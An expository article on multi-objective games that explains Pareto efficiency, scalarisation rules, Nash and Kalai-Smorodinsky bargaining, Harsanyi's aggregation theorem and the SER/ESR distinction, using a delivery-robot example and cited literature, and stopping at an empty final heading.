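# Multi-objective games: finding strategies that balance several values at once

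## Games in which each outcome is scored on several values

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Usually, each player assigns one number to every possible outcome and tries to reach an outcome with a high number. In a multi-objective game, each player instead gives every outcome several scores, one for each thing the player cares about. A delivery company, for example, may score a trip on speed and on safety, often without an agreed rate for trading one against the other. Each score comes from a separate preference function over the outcomes, called an *objective*. The problem is to find strategies that balance the objectives sensibly while other players pursue their own.

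The study of these games goes back to *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956), which extended the theory of two-player zero-sum games from single scores to lists of scores. *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs* (Shapley and Rigby, 1959) then described the stable outcomes of such games when the relative worth of the scores is unknown.

### Games with a single number

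The simplest way to write down a game is the normal form, which lists the players, the *actions* available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Everyone chooses once, without seeing what the others choose. The textbook example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs* (Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022). The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

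| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player need not settle on one action. A *mixed strategy* is a choice of action by lottery, with fixed probabilities; a pure strategy is the special case in which one action has probability 1. To value a mixed strategy, take every combination of actions, multiply its payoff by the probability that the combination comes up, and add the results. In symbols, if $s_j(a_j)$ is the probability with which player $j$ chooses action $a_j$, the *expected payoff* of player $i$ is

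$$p_i(s) = \sum_{a} p_i(a) \prod_{j} s_j(a_j).$$

The probabilities multiply because the players draw from their lotteries independently. If both prisoners toss a fair coin, each cell of the table comes up a quarter of the time, and each player expects (−1 − 3 + 0 − 2)/4 = −1.5.

A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against what the others are doing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, Defect is better than Cooperate whatever the other player does (0 beats −1, and −2 beats −3), so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Some games have an equilibrium only if players choose their actions by lottery. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent can exploit any strategy except choosing each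 action with probability one third. This is also a *zero-sum game*, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. Dantzig (1956), in *Constructive Proof of the Min-Max Theorem*, recalls the early finding that a player who always makes the same pure choice in such games is usually at a disadvantage.

Many situations also unfold over time. The standard model for these is the *Markov game*, which is played over several steps. The players' joint action at each step affects both their payoffs and the next state.

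### Payoff vectors and Pareto dominance

A multi-objective game has the same players and actions as a single-objective game, but its payoff function returns a list of $d$ numbers, called the *payoff vector*, instead of one number. The expected payoff vector of a mixed strategy is still the probability-weighted average of the possible payoff vectors, computed separately for each objective.

Sometimes the scores can be combined into a single number, by a weighted sum or some other rule, and the game can then be analysed with ordinary game theory. Rigby's historical note to the 1959 paper describes a case in which analysts could not find the right weights. Rigby's operations research group had to analyse a combat situation in which one side was moving forces and the other was trying to delay them. Each pair of strategies produced both a delay and losses to the moving side. Both would count in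 the battle that followed, so some exchange rate between them had to exist, but the group's attempts to estimate it failed completely. The analysts instead chose several arbitrary weightings and solved the resulting single-number games, which Rigby calls "a rather unsatisfactory expedient". The problem then went to Shapley.

Without an exchange rate, some comparisons are still safe. A payoff vector $u$ *Pareto-dominates* a vector $v$ if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

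$$u_j \ge v_j \ \text{for every } j, \quad \text{and} \quad u_j > v_j \ \text{for some } j.$$

So (4, 2) dominates (3, 2). Neither (4, 0) nor (0, 4) dominates the other, and ranking them requires a judgment about how much each objective matters. A strategy is *Pareto-efficient* if no available alternative dominates it, and the *Pareto front* is the set of payoff vectors of all the efficient strategies. *MOMAland* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024), a collection of test problems for learning agents, uses "Pareto set" only for the strategies themselves, but other authors often use the two terms interchangeably. An efficient strategy can stop being efficient when a new alternative becomes available.

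### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot can drive Fast, Careful or Moderate, and is scored on speed and safety, in that order. A second player, representing everyone else on the road, determines whether traffic is light or heavy. Heavy traffic halves the robot's speed gain from driving Fast and changes nothing else. The table gives only the robot's payoff vectors, because the other player's payoffs do not affect which of the robot's responses are efficient.

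| Robot's strategy | Light traffic | Heavy traffic | Efficient without lotteries | Efficient with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | in both | in both |
| Careful | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | in both | in both |
| Moderate | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | in both | in heavy traffic only |
| Even lottery over Fast and Careful | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | not available | in light traffic only |

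If the robot must pick a single action, all three are efficient in any traffic, because Fast is the quickest, Careful is the safest, and Moderate is safer than Fast and quicker than Careful.

The robot can also choose at random, driving Fast with probability $p$ and Careful otherwise. In light traffic this lottery averages $(4p,\ 4(1-p))$, which dominates Moderate's (1.5, 1.5) for every $p$ from 3/8 to 5/8. An even lottery, for example, averages (2, 2). In heavy traffic the lottery with probability $p$ averages $(2p,\ 4(1-p))$. Matching Moderate on speed then requires $p$ to be at least 3/4, while matching it on safety requires $p$ to be at most 5/8. No lottery does both, so Moderate is efficient in heavy traffic.

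When outcomes are scored as vectors, a mixture of two options can beat a third that neither beats alone. This can't happen in a game with single-number scores, because an average never exceeds the largest of the numbers that go into it. In such a game, an action that was a best response therefore remains one when lotteries are allowed.

Ismaili (2018), in *On Existence, Mixtures, Computation and Efficiency in Multi-objective Games*, objects to letting a lottery's average dominate an outcome that is efficient among the pure actions. In the paper's example, a single agent chooses among the outcomes (1, 4), (2, 2) and (4, 1). The balanced outcome (2, 2) is efficient among the three, but an even lottery over the other two averages (2.5, 2.5) and dominates it. Ismaili calls this a severe inconsistency, adding that a risk-averse agent might well prefer the sure (2, 2), and proposes accepting any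 lottery over actions that are each efficient among the pure actions.

The charge of inconsistency seems too strong to me-neutral ears

Adding options can make an old one dominated under any notion of dominance. The point about risk is stronger. On any single delivery in light traffic, the robot is either fast and unsafe or slow and safe. It never scores (2, 2), which is only its average over many deliveries. Shapley (1956), in the RAND memorandum that became the 1959 paper, assumes that a lottery over vectors is equivalent to its average, and most later work does the same. Whether that assumption suits a player depends on whether they care about each trip or about the long run. Ismaili's repair also has a drawback. In heavy traffic it accepts the even lottery over Fast and Careful, which averages (1, 2), although driving Moderate two times in three and Careful otherwise gives the same average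 speed score and a higher average safety score of about 2.33.

### One player with two objectives, or two players with one each

A pair of numbers such as (2, 2) can describe the speed and safety of one robot, or the payoffs of two people who each have one objective. The same definition of Pareto dominance applies to both, so the two situations are easy to confuse.

If averages are what matter, the robot makes a mistake by driving Moderate in light traffic, and it can correct that mistake without anyone's help because it controls its own choice. Efficiency across one player's objectives is therefore a minimal rule for choosing. The player discards any option that an available alternative dominates, then needs some further reason to pick among the rest.

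Efficiency across players is a standard by which an onlooker might judge the result for the group, not a rule of this kind. Each cell of the prisoner's dilemma can be written as a vector with one entry per prisoner. Mutual cooperation, at (−1, −1), dominates mutual defection, at (−2, −2), which is the only inefficient cell. Yet mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium. Neither prisoner can move the pair to mutual cooperation alone, and one who tries goes from −2 to −3. The standard is also weak, since (−3, 0) meets it even though one prisoner bears the whole loss. In a zero-sum game with single-number payoffs, every outcome is efficient, because any gain for one player is a loss for the other.

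It is sometimes a matter of judgement whether to model an organization as one player with several objectives or as several players. A company with a sales department and a safety department could be described either way. The paper *Games with vector-valued payoffs and their application to competition between organizations* relates Shapley's equilibrium to a model in which each player's internal "factions" play a bargaining game. A reasonable test is whether the departments can act alone. The company is a single player if they must agree on one instruction to the robot, and two players if each controls something the other cannot.

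A game can have both several players and several objectives. The payoffs of a joint strategy then form a matrix, with a row for each player and a column for each objective. When the players are a team and receive the same payoff vector, the rows are identical, and one can compare joint strategies by ordinary Pareto dominance. Felten and colleagues note that extending this comparison to games where the rows differ is not straightforward.

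A commuting game in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the two notions can differ. Two commuters each take a taxi or a train and want to keep both cost and travel time low. A taxi costs 20, or 10 each if they share it, and takes 10 units of time. A train ticket costs 5 and the journey takes 30. The payoffs are negative because lower cost and shorter travel time are better.

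| | Taxi | Train |
|---|---|---|
| **Taxi** | (−10, −10); (−10, −10) | (−20, −10); (−5, −30) |
| **Train** | (−5, −30); (−20, −10) | (−5, −30); (−5, −30) |

Suppose one person takes the taxi and the other the train. Each is responding efficiently, because the taxi passenger could save money only by losing time, and the train passenger could save time only by spending more. Together they spend 25 and travel for 40. If they had shared a taxi, they would have spent 20 and travelled for 20, which is better on both totals. Sharing does not dominate for each person individually, however, since the train passenger would pay 5 more. Choices that are efficient for each person can therefore produce an inefficient total.

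### Why other players make the problem harder

In ordinary multi-objective optimisation, one decision-maker chooses from a fixed set of options, so the Pareto front doesn't change. The calculation may be long, but an engineer can do it once, show the front to the decision-maker, and leave the choice to them.

In a game, the front moves, as it does for the robot when traffic changes. In light traffic, the front is the straight line from (4, 0) to (0, 4), along which the robot loses one unit of safety for each unit of speed gained. In heavy traffic, the front bends at Moderate. Moving from Careful to Moderate loses about 1.7 units of safety per unit of speed gained, and moving from Moderate to Fast loses 3. The even lottery over Fast and Careful, which is efficient on an empty road, is now a poor choice, and Moderate has become a good one even though its own scores have not changed.

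The other player may mix too. If traffic is heavy with probability $q$, Fast averages $(4-2q,\ 0)$, and some lottery over Fast and Careful dominates Moderate exactly when $q$ is below 0.8. The robot therefore needs a fairly good estimate of how other road users behave before it can tell whether Moderate is worth considering.

The commuters face a milder version of the same difficulty. Taxi and train are both efficient for each commuter whatever the other does, but the taxi saves 20 units of time at an extra cost of 5 if the other commuter shares the ride and 15 if not. A commuter might be willing to pay the lower price but not the higher one.

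Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, give the example of traffic signals at two neighbouring junctions. Each controller trades throughput against fairness between its queues, and cars leaving one junction join the queues at the other. Whether either controller can let more cars through without treating some queue unfairly therefore depends on the other's timing. Lin and colleagues conclude that one cannot compute each player's efficient strategies separately and then combine them. The strategies have to be efficient against one another, which is the idea behind Shapley's equilibrium. When the controllers learn by trial and error, each is also estimating a front that shifts as the other learns.

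## Rules for combining several preference functions into one choice

In light traffic, every lottery over Fast and Careful is Pareto-efficient across the delivery robot's own objectives, with payoffs on the line from (4, 0) to (0, 4). The robot's owner needs a further rule to choose among these lotteries. Many such rules are *scalarisations*, which turn a payoff vector into a single number for the robot to maximise. The function a player uses to do this is its *utility function*. Other rules rank the vectors directly. People defend all these rules as ways of striking a balance, but the rules differ in what counts as balance.

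The results here concern the robot's average payoffs over many trips. Applying a rule to each trip before averaging can give a different answer.

### Five rules applied to the robot

As before, $p$ is the probability of driving Fast, and the robot averages $(4p,\ 4(1-p))$. The *weighted sum*, or linear scalarisation, of a payoff vector $u$ is

$$W(u)=\sum_j w_j u_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

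The weights determine how much of one value makup for a loss of another. With 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on speed, a point of safety is worth 1.5 points of speed, however much of either the robot already has. Under this rule, a strategy is balanced when no available trade between the values would raise the weighted score. Equal weights give the robot a score of 2 for every $p$, so Fast, Careful and every lottery between them tie.

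*Max-min* balances the objectives by maximising the lowest score, $\min_j u_j$. The smaller of $4p$ and $4(1-p)$ is greatest at $p = 1/2$, so the robot tosses a fair coin and averages (2, 2). Max-min ranks (2, 2) and (2, 3) equally. A refinement called *leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest scores, and so on, so it ranks (2, 3) higher.

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) point out in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that a weighted sum may sacrifice one objective to raise the total, while max-min often gives poor results overall. For instance, max-min ranks (1, 1) above (0.9, 100). As a compromise, they use the generalised Gini function, which sorts the scores from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, (0.9, 100) scores about 33.9 and (1, 1) scores 1. The robot still ends up at (2, 2),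 because moving points from a higher score to a lower one without changing the total always raises the Gini value until the two are equal.

The *product rule* needs a *fallback point* $d$, the payoff vector that results if the player settles on no compromise. Among options at least as good as the fallback on every objective, it maximises

$$\prod_j (u_j - d_j).$$

Suppose the robot can always leave the parcel at the depot and score (0, 0). The product of the two gains over this fallback is then $16p(1-p)$, which again peaks at the even lottery, where the average score is (2, 2). Balance is now proportional, in that raising one objective's gain by a small percentage from this point lowers the other's by at least as large a percentage. The choice depends heavily on the fallback. If the fallback is instead a courier on foot who scores (1, 0), the robot should average (2.5, 1.5).

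Under *strict priority*, the player ranks the objectives and uses a lower one only to break ties on those above it. Ranking safety above speed gives (0, 4). This rule hardly balances the two, because no gain in speed can make up for even the smallest loss of safety.

A *threshold* rule maximises one objective subject to minimum levels of the others:

$$\text{maximise } u_k \ \text{ subject to } \ u_j \ge t_j \ \text{ for every } j \ne k.$$

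The rule "safety at least 1, then speed" requires $4(1-p) \ge 1$, so $p$ can be at most 3/4. Maximizing speed then sets $p = 3/4$, and the robot averages (3, 1). Under this rule, a balanced strategy meets the minimum for one value and does as well as possible on the other. If no strategy meets the minimum, the owner has to lower the minimum before the rule can select one.

| Rule | Light traffic, lotteries available | Light traffic, one fixed action | Heavy traffic, lotteries available |
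|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Fast, Careful and all lotteries between them tie | Fast and Careful tie | (0, 4) |
| Max-min or leximin | (2, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Product, fallback (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.2, 2) |
| Safety first | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Safety at least 1, then speed | (3, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.67, 1) |

Max-min and the product rule agree in light traffic only because the front there is symmetric. In heavy traffic, the robot always drives Moderate under max-min, but under the product rule it drives Careful one time in five and Moderate otherwise. This lowers average speed by a fifth but raises average safety by a third.

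### Compromises that no weights can select

If the robot has to stick to one driving mode, Moderate is efficient in light traffic, but no weighted sum selects it. With weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on safety, Fast scores $4w$, Careful scores $4(1-w)$ and Moderate scores 1.5. Since either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least one half, the better of Fast and Careful always scores at least 2. An owner who tried every pair of weights and looked only at the winners would therefore miss Moderate.

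Efficient points like this are *unsupported*. On a graph with speed on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical, the weights set the slope of a straight line, and maximising the weighted sum means moving that line outwards until it reaches the last option. Moderate lies below the line joining Fast and Careful, because its scores add up to 3 and theirs each add up to 4. The moving line therefore always passes Moderate before it reaches at least one of the other two. Max-min, the product rule and the threshold rule can all select Moderate, as the table shows.

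A robot that can attain two payoff vectors can use lotteries to attain every point on the segment between them, so the attainable set is convex. This means a straight line (or a plane or its equivalent, if there are more than two objectives) can be drawn through any efficient point with the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives weights under which no attainable point scores higher. Every efficient strategy is therefore optimal for some weights when lotteries are available.

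A strategy can be optimal under a weighted sum without being selected, because other strategies may tie with it. In light traffic, the even lottery is optimal only at exactly equal weights, where it ties with everything else on the front. Moving the weight on speed from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the robot from always driving Careful to always driving Fast. In heavy traffic, the front has a corner at Moderate, so any weight on speed strictly between 5/8 and 3/4 selects Moderate alone. But (1.2, 2) lies on a flat stretch of the front, so it can be optimal only in a tie. When a player has finitely many actions and the others' strategies are fixed, the corners of the front are always single actions, so a lottery can maximize a weighted sum but never scores higher than the best single action.

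Algorithm designers often settle for the *convex coverage set*, which contains the solutions that are best for at least one choice of weights. Siddique and colleagues use it to approximate the Pareto front, and prove that the best policies under rules such as the Gini function belong to it. In the robot's case, this holds only if lotteries are allowed. If the robot must choose a single action, the Gini function with weights 2/3 and 1/3 gives Moderate 1.5 and Fast 4/3, so the winner, Moderate, lies outside the set.

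### Changing the units

Suppose an engineer measures speed in units half as large. The robot's options are the same, but Fast now scores (8, 0) and Moderate (3, 1.5), while Careful stays at (0, 4). Equal weights, which used to produce a tie, now select Fast. Max-min sets $8p$ equal to $4(1-p)$, so $p$ falls to 1/3 and the robot averages (4/3, 8/3) in the old units. The product doubles for every $p$, so the best $p$ is still 1/2 and the robot still averages (2, 2) in the old units. Safety first and the safety threshold also give the same results as before, because neither compares an amount of speed with an amount of safety.

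Halving the weight on speed relative to the weight on safety corrects the weighted sum. The correction is needed because "equal weights" is not neutral: it sets an exchange rate between speed and safety that depends on the units. Max-min is more sensitive to the choice of scale because it also depends on where zero is. Adding 2 to every speed score changes the robot's choice under max-min to (1, 3) in the old scores, but doesn't change its choice under a weighted sum. The choice under the product rule also stays the same, provided the fallback's speed score goes up by 2 as well.

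### Nash's bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) arrived at the product by addressing the units problem. He asked what two rational people should expect from a bargain when each person's satisfaction is measured on a numerical scale with an arbitrary zero and unit. He set each zero at what that person gets without a deal and left the units free. He allowed lotteries between outcomes, so the attainable set is convex. He then made three assumptions about the agreement: no attainable point is better for both people; if the situation is symmetric, both get the same; and if they would agree on a point from a large set of possibilities, they would still agree on it if some of the other possibilities were no longer available.

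The proof starts by rescaling both people's units so that the attainable point with the largest product of scores becomes (1, 1). No attainable point can then have scores that add up to more than 2, because mixing a little of such a point into (1, 1) would give a product above 1. The attainable set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line $u_1+u_2=2$. If the whole square were attainable, (1, 1) would be the only choice satisfying symmetry and efficiency. Shrinking the square back to the original set leaves (1, 1) attainable, so it remains the agreement.

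In Nash's example, Bill trades Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 on the paper's utility scales, but these gains cannot be compared with each other because the unit of each scale is arbitrary.

Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, use the product of the parties' scores to grade algorithms that look for solutions several parties could accept. They object to averaging the scores because a result that is excellent for one party and nearly worthless to another can still average well. Scores of 9 and 1 have the same average as scores of 5 and 5, but their product is 9 rather than 25.

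Using the product inside a single player means treating the player's objectives as the bargainers, which makes the fallback hard to define. Two people who fail to agree can walk away without a deal, but speed and safety have no comparable outcome, so the owner has to specify a fallback. The example of the courier on foot shows how much depends on that choice.

The assumption about losing other possibilities can also be disputed. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces Nash's axioms with four others and proves that exactly one solution satisfies them. It picks the efficient point at which both sides get the same fraction of the most they could have gained over the fallback. In heavy traffic the robot could reach 2 on speed or 4 on safety, so it would average about (1.09, 2.18), roughly 55% of each. This is in effect max-min after rescaling each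 objective by its best attainable gain, so changing the units does not affect the choice.

### Ways of normalising

The same kind of rescaling can stop a change of units from affecting weighted sums. Usually, the worst available option on each objective gets a 0 and the best gets a 1. With equal weights, however, this assumes that the full available range of speed matters as much as the full range of safety. When heavy traffic shrinks the range of speed from 4 to 2, each point of speed counts for twice as much. Careful and Fast then have normalised totals of 1, and Moderate has 0.75 + 0.375 = 1.125. Equal weights therefore select Moderate, although they select Careful on the raw scores.

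The available range can also depend on options that nobody would take. Adding a wrong turn that scores (−6, 0) in heavy traffic widens the range of speed from 2 to 8, and Careful wins again.

The owner could instead take the range over every option that might ever be possible, not just those available today. If that includes driving in light traffic, speed runs from 0 to 4 on any road. Adding a wrong turn to today's options then changes nothing, as long as its scores fall within the wider ranges. The drawback is that the owner has to list all the possible options.

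Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive both kinds of normalisation from axioms. Their planner ranks options for a society, treats everyone alike, respects unanimous preferences and handles risk consistently. Such a planner cannot both ignore people's preferences about unavailable options and keep the same ranking when the list of available options changes. If the ranking may depend, in a limited way, on which options are available, the planner must add up scores normalised over those options. If it may depend instead on preferences about unavailable options, the planner must normalise over all possible options. Peitler and Schlag favour normalising over the available options for bargaining and over all possible options for public policy.

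In their pricing example, the choice of scale changes which option ranks higher. A monopolist can charge students \$20 and adults \$35, or charge everyone \$30. Consumer surplus is the value that buyers get beyond what they pay. With separate prices it is \$10,000 for students and \$61,250 for adults, and with a single price it is \$2,500 and \$80,000. The single price therefore gives the larger total in dollars. A planner could instead measure each group's surplus as a fraction of what the group would get if the firm charged no more than its costs. Separate prices then give both groups 0.25, while the single price gives students about 0.06 and adults about 0.33. On this scale, separate prices rank higher if the groups are equally large.

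Averaging people's weights instead of their scores raises the same question. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages the weights that different stakeholders give to the criteria for allocating transplants, and notes that this requires a common normalisation. One could scale each person's weights so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. If one stakeholder cares only about the first of two criteria and another cares equally about both, the averaged weights favour the first by 3 to 1 under the first scaling and by about 2.4 to 1 under the second.

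Even the choice of which objectives to list implicitly gives some values more weight than others. *Combining individual preference utility functions*, a forum post about merging the preferences of many people, warns that simple summing may give a majority too much strength. Similarly, an engineer who scores collisions and near misses as separate objectives counts safety twice.

### Harsanyi's theorem

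The best-known argument for weighted sums is that rival rules violate the *independence axiom* of the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Under this axiom, if A is better than B, then a lottery between A and C is better than the same lottery with B in place of A. Max-min and the product rule both rank a coin toss between Fast and Careful above both Fast and Careful. Fast is equivalent to a coin toss with Fast on both sides, so if the coin toss between Fast and Careful is better than Fast, the axiom implies that Careful is better than Fast. The same reasoning with Careful implies the opposite, that Fast is better than Careful. Peitler and Schlag use this argument to show that no ranking that obeys the standard axioms can agree with either Nash's bargaining solution or Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

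Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, worked out where the axioms lead. His subject was the good of a society and its members, but the mathematics is the same for a player and its objectives. Suppose that each objective ranks lotteries by the average of some number $U_j$, that the overall ranking goes by the average of some number $V$, and that two lotteries which tie on every objective also tie overall. Then

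$$V(x) = b + \sum_j w_j U_j(x)$$

for some constant $b$ and weights $w_j$. If an improvement on one objective with no loss on the others always counts as an improvement overall, one can choose weights that are all positive.

Lotteries with the same averages on every objective must tie overall, so a lottery's overall value depends only on its list of averages. If a fair coin toss decides between two lotteries, the resulting list of averages lies halfway between their lists. Because $V$ is also an average, the overall value must lie halfway between their values. A biased coin shifts both the list and the value in the same proportion. The only functions that respect every such mixture are weighted sums plus a constant. For the robot, this means that if Fast and Careful are equally good overall, the even lottery between them cannot be better than either. Peitler and Schlag report that Harsanyi's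 original proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired in various ways.

The theorem also holds approximately. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the overall ranking nearly satisfies the unanimity condition, it is close to a weighted sum.

### How far the theorem supports weighted sums

In *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, Kinney (2025) applies the theorem to a single agent who wants predictions to be both accurate and fair. He imagines a separate agent for each measure, who cares only about that measure, and treats the overall judgement as the group's joint judgement. He concludes that people should argue about the weights and the shape of each $U_j$, but not about whether to add the $U_j$ together.

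Leaving the weights open is a large gap. Kinney thinks people have to settle them by deliberation, and warns that a measure with a wide range can outweigh one with a narrow range. He scores COMPAS, a program for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, at −0.740 on a logarithmic measure of accuracy and −0.145 on a measure of equal treatment. The accuracy measure has no lower limit, while the equal treatment measure can't fall below −1. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify adding the two scores as they stand.

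Some critics reject the independence axiom for overall judgements. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, traces this doubt to the economist Peter Diamond in 1967. If two patients need the same kidney, tossing a coin seems fairer than handing it to one of them, even though one will go without either way. This objection is serious when the preference functions represent different people, but it has much less force when they represent one player's values, such as speed and safety, because values are not owed a fair chance.

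The condition about ties is also controversial. It requires a coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) to tie with one between (4, 4) and (0, 0), because both give each objective an even chance of 4 or 0. Yet if the numbers are the welfare of two people, the first toss is certain to leave one far worse off than the other, while the second leaves them equal. Kinney discusses Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument that what matters is how people fare once the uncertainty is resolved. He grants that it has significant force for real people, but replies that his short-sighted agents are only a device, so nobody is there to be wronged.

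This answers the complaint about injustice but not every reason for preferring one coin toss to the other. An owner whose customers pay only for trips that are both fast and safe should prefer the toss between (4, 4) and (0, 0). Kinney allows for such cases by adding functions that depend on several measures at once to the sum. The theorem still holds, but the advice to use a weighted sum is then much weaker.

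Kinney also points out that the argument needs the condition about ties, and that a different principle, on which a lottery is better overall if it is strictly better on every objective, does not by itself force a weighted sum. This matters only when no lottery beats another on every objective, as when two objectives are exact opposites. Otherwise, the principle implies the condition about ties. Suppose two lotteries tie on every objective but the first is better overall. Mixing a tiny amount of something worse on every objective into the first, and a tiny amount of something better on every objective into the second, would make the second strictly better on every objective but still worse overall, which the principle forbids. In light traffic the even lottery beats Moderate on both speed and safety, so the theorem still applies to the robot's owner.

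The longest-running dispute is about what the $U_j$ measure. They are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, numbers chosen so that their averages reproduce someone's ranking of lotteries. Sen and Weymark objected that these numbers need not measure well-being, so their sum need not be the total well-being that utilitarians had in mind. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one, so Harsanyi was making a vague idea precise, not confusing two quantities.

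The distinction matters for the robot whoever is right about well-being, because the robot's scores have a meaning of their own. An owner for whom a late parcel is a disaster may prefer a steady speed of 2 to an even chance of 4 or 0. The $U_j$ for speed is then a curve that flattens as speed rises, not the speed score itself. Harsanyi's theorem then supports adding up the values of such curves on each trip, but not maximising a weighted sum of the robot's average scores.

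## Whether to combine the values before or after averaging over chance

The rules for combining objectives turned the robot's average payoffs into one number. A player could instead combine the payoffs from each trip and then average the results. Röpke and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter who wants journeys to be both quick and comfortable, and whose utility function multiplies the two payoffs. The commuter's payoffs are (0, 2) one day and (2, 0) the next. The utility is 0 on each day, so the average utility is also 0. But the average payoffs are (1, 1), which have a utility of 1.

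In symbols, let $f_i$ be player $i$'s utility function and $\mathbf{p}_i(a)$ the payoff vector that player $i$ receives from the joint action $a$. As before, $s_j(a_j)$ is the probability with which player $j$ chooses action $a_j$. *Scalarised expected returns* (SER) average the payoff vectors first and then apply the utility function:

$$\text{SER}_i(s) = f_i\Big(\sum_{a} \mathbf{p}_i(a) \prod_{j} s_j(a_j)\Big).$$

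*Expected scalarised returns* (ESR) apply the utility function to each outcome first and then average:

$$\text{ESR}_i(s) = \sum_{a} f_i\big(\mathbf{p}_i(a)\big) \prod_{j} s_j(a_j).$$

Combining the values before or after averaging gives the same result if the utility function is a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The results are also the same if every player uses a single fixed action, since there is then only one outcome to average.

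### The robot's choice under each criterion

Suppose the robot follows the product rule in light traffic, with (0, 0) as the fallback. Under SER, it tosses a fair coin to choose between Fast and Careful, which averages (2, 2) and gives a utility of 4. Under ESR, the coin toss has a utility of 0, because every trip scores zero on either speed or safety. Moderate has a utility of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 on every trip, so the robot always drives Moderate, even though the coin toss is better on average on both objectives.

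The table compares the criteria for several rules. For the threshold rule, a trip's utility is its speed if safety is at least 1, and zero otherwise.

| Rule | Choice under SER | Choice under ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Fast, Careful and all lotteries between them tie | Fast, Careful and all lotteries between them tie |
| Max-min | Even lottery, averaging (2, 2) | Moderate |
| Product, fallback (0, 0) | Even lottery, averaging (2, 2) | Moderate |
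| Safety at least 1, then speed | Fast three times in four, averaging (3, 1) | Moderate |

Under ESR, a lottery's value is the average of the values of its actions, so it never exceeds the value of the best single action. The robot therefore makes the same choice as when it had to stick to one driving mode. The choice of criterion can matter a lot. Under SER, the robot satisfies the threshold rule "safety at least 1" even though it scores 0 on safety on three trips out of four.

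Lin and colleagues treat this kind of conflict with Pareto dominance as a reason to avoid ESR. In their example, an agent's utility is the sum of the square roots of its two scores, and it can choose among (0.4, 0.4), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Under ESR it picks (0.4, 0.4), which has a utility of about 1.26, while the others have a utility of 1. But choosing between the other two with equal probability gives average scores of (0.5, 0.5), which are higher on both. This counts against ESR only if the agent cares about its average scores.

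Searching only the Pareto front of average payoffs can miss the best strategy for an agent that cares about each outcome. Röpke's doctoral dissertation, *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (2026), describes a case study with two simulated decision-makers who maximise expected utility. Both did best with a strategy that was not on the front, because its average payoffs were Pareto-dominated. Röpke proposes keeping the whole distribution of payoff vectors for each candidate strategy, so that the search does not discard such options too early.

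### Single trips and long runs

*A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) recommends SER if a game is played many times and the user's utility depends on the average payoff, and ESR if it depends on the payoff of a single play.

Repeating a decision many times does not by itself justify SER. Suppose a doctor scores a treatment on pain relief and on freedom from side effects. A patient who takes it once gets one outcome, so the doctor should value each possible outcome and then average, as ESR does. A health service that treats thousands of patients can predict the average scores closely, but each patient still gets only one outcome. If half the patients get full relief with severe side effects and the other half get no relief and no side effects, the averages look balanced although no patient has a balanced result.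 SER is better suited to resources the service pools across patients, such as spending and bed use, because a patient who needs little can offset one who needs a lot.

Many cases lie in between. Suppose the robot's owner applies the product rule to the average payoffs over $n$ trips, and the robot tosses a fresh fair coin between Fast and Careful for each trip. If $k$ of the trips are Fast, the owner's utility is $16k(n-k)/n^2$. The average of $k(n-k)$ is $n(n-1)/4$, so the expected utility is

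$$4\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

This is 0 for one trip, as under ESR, 2 for two trips and about 2.67 for three, and it approaches the SER value of 4 as the number of trips grows. Moderate gives 2.25 however many trips there are, so the lottery is better from three trips onwards. A robot that remembers its previous trip could do better still by alternating between Fast and Careful, which averages exactly (2, 2) over every two trips.

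In a Markov game, the owner also has to decide what counts as one outcome. Lin and colleagues define ESR by applying the utility function to the payoffs at each step and adding up the results. They note that if the function is nonlinear, this differs from adding up the payoffs first and applying the function to the total. Suppose utility is the product of the two scores, and the robot scores (4, 0) on one stage of a delivery and (0, 4) on the other. Each stage has a utility of 0, so the sum is 0, but the total score is (4, 4), which has a utility of 16. An owner who cares about whole deliveries should apply the function to the total.

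### A game with no equilibrium under SER

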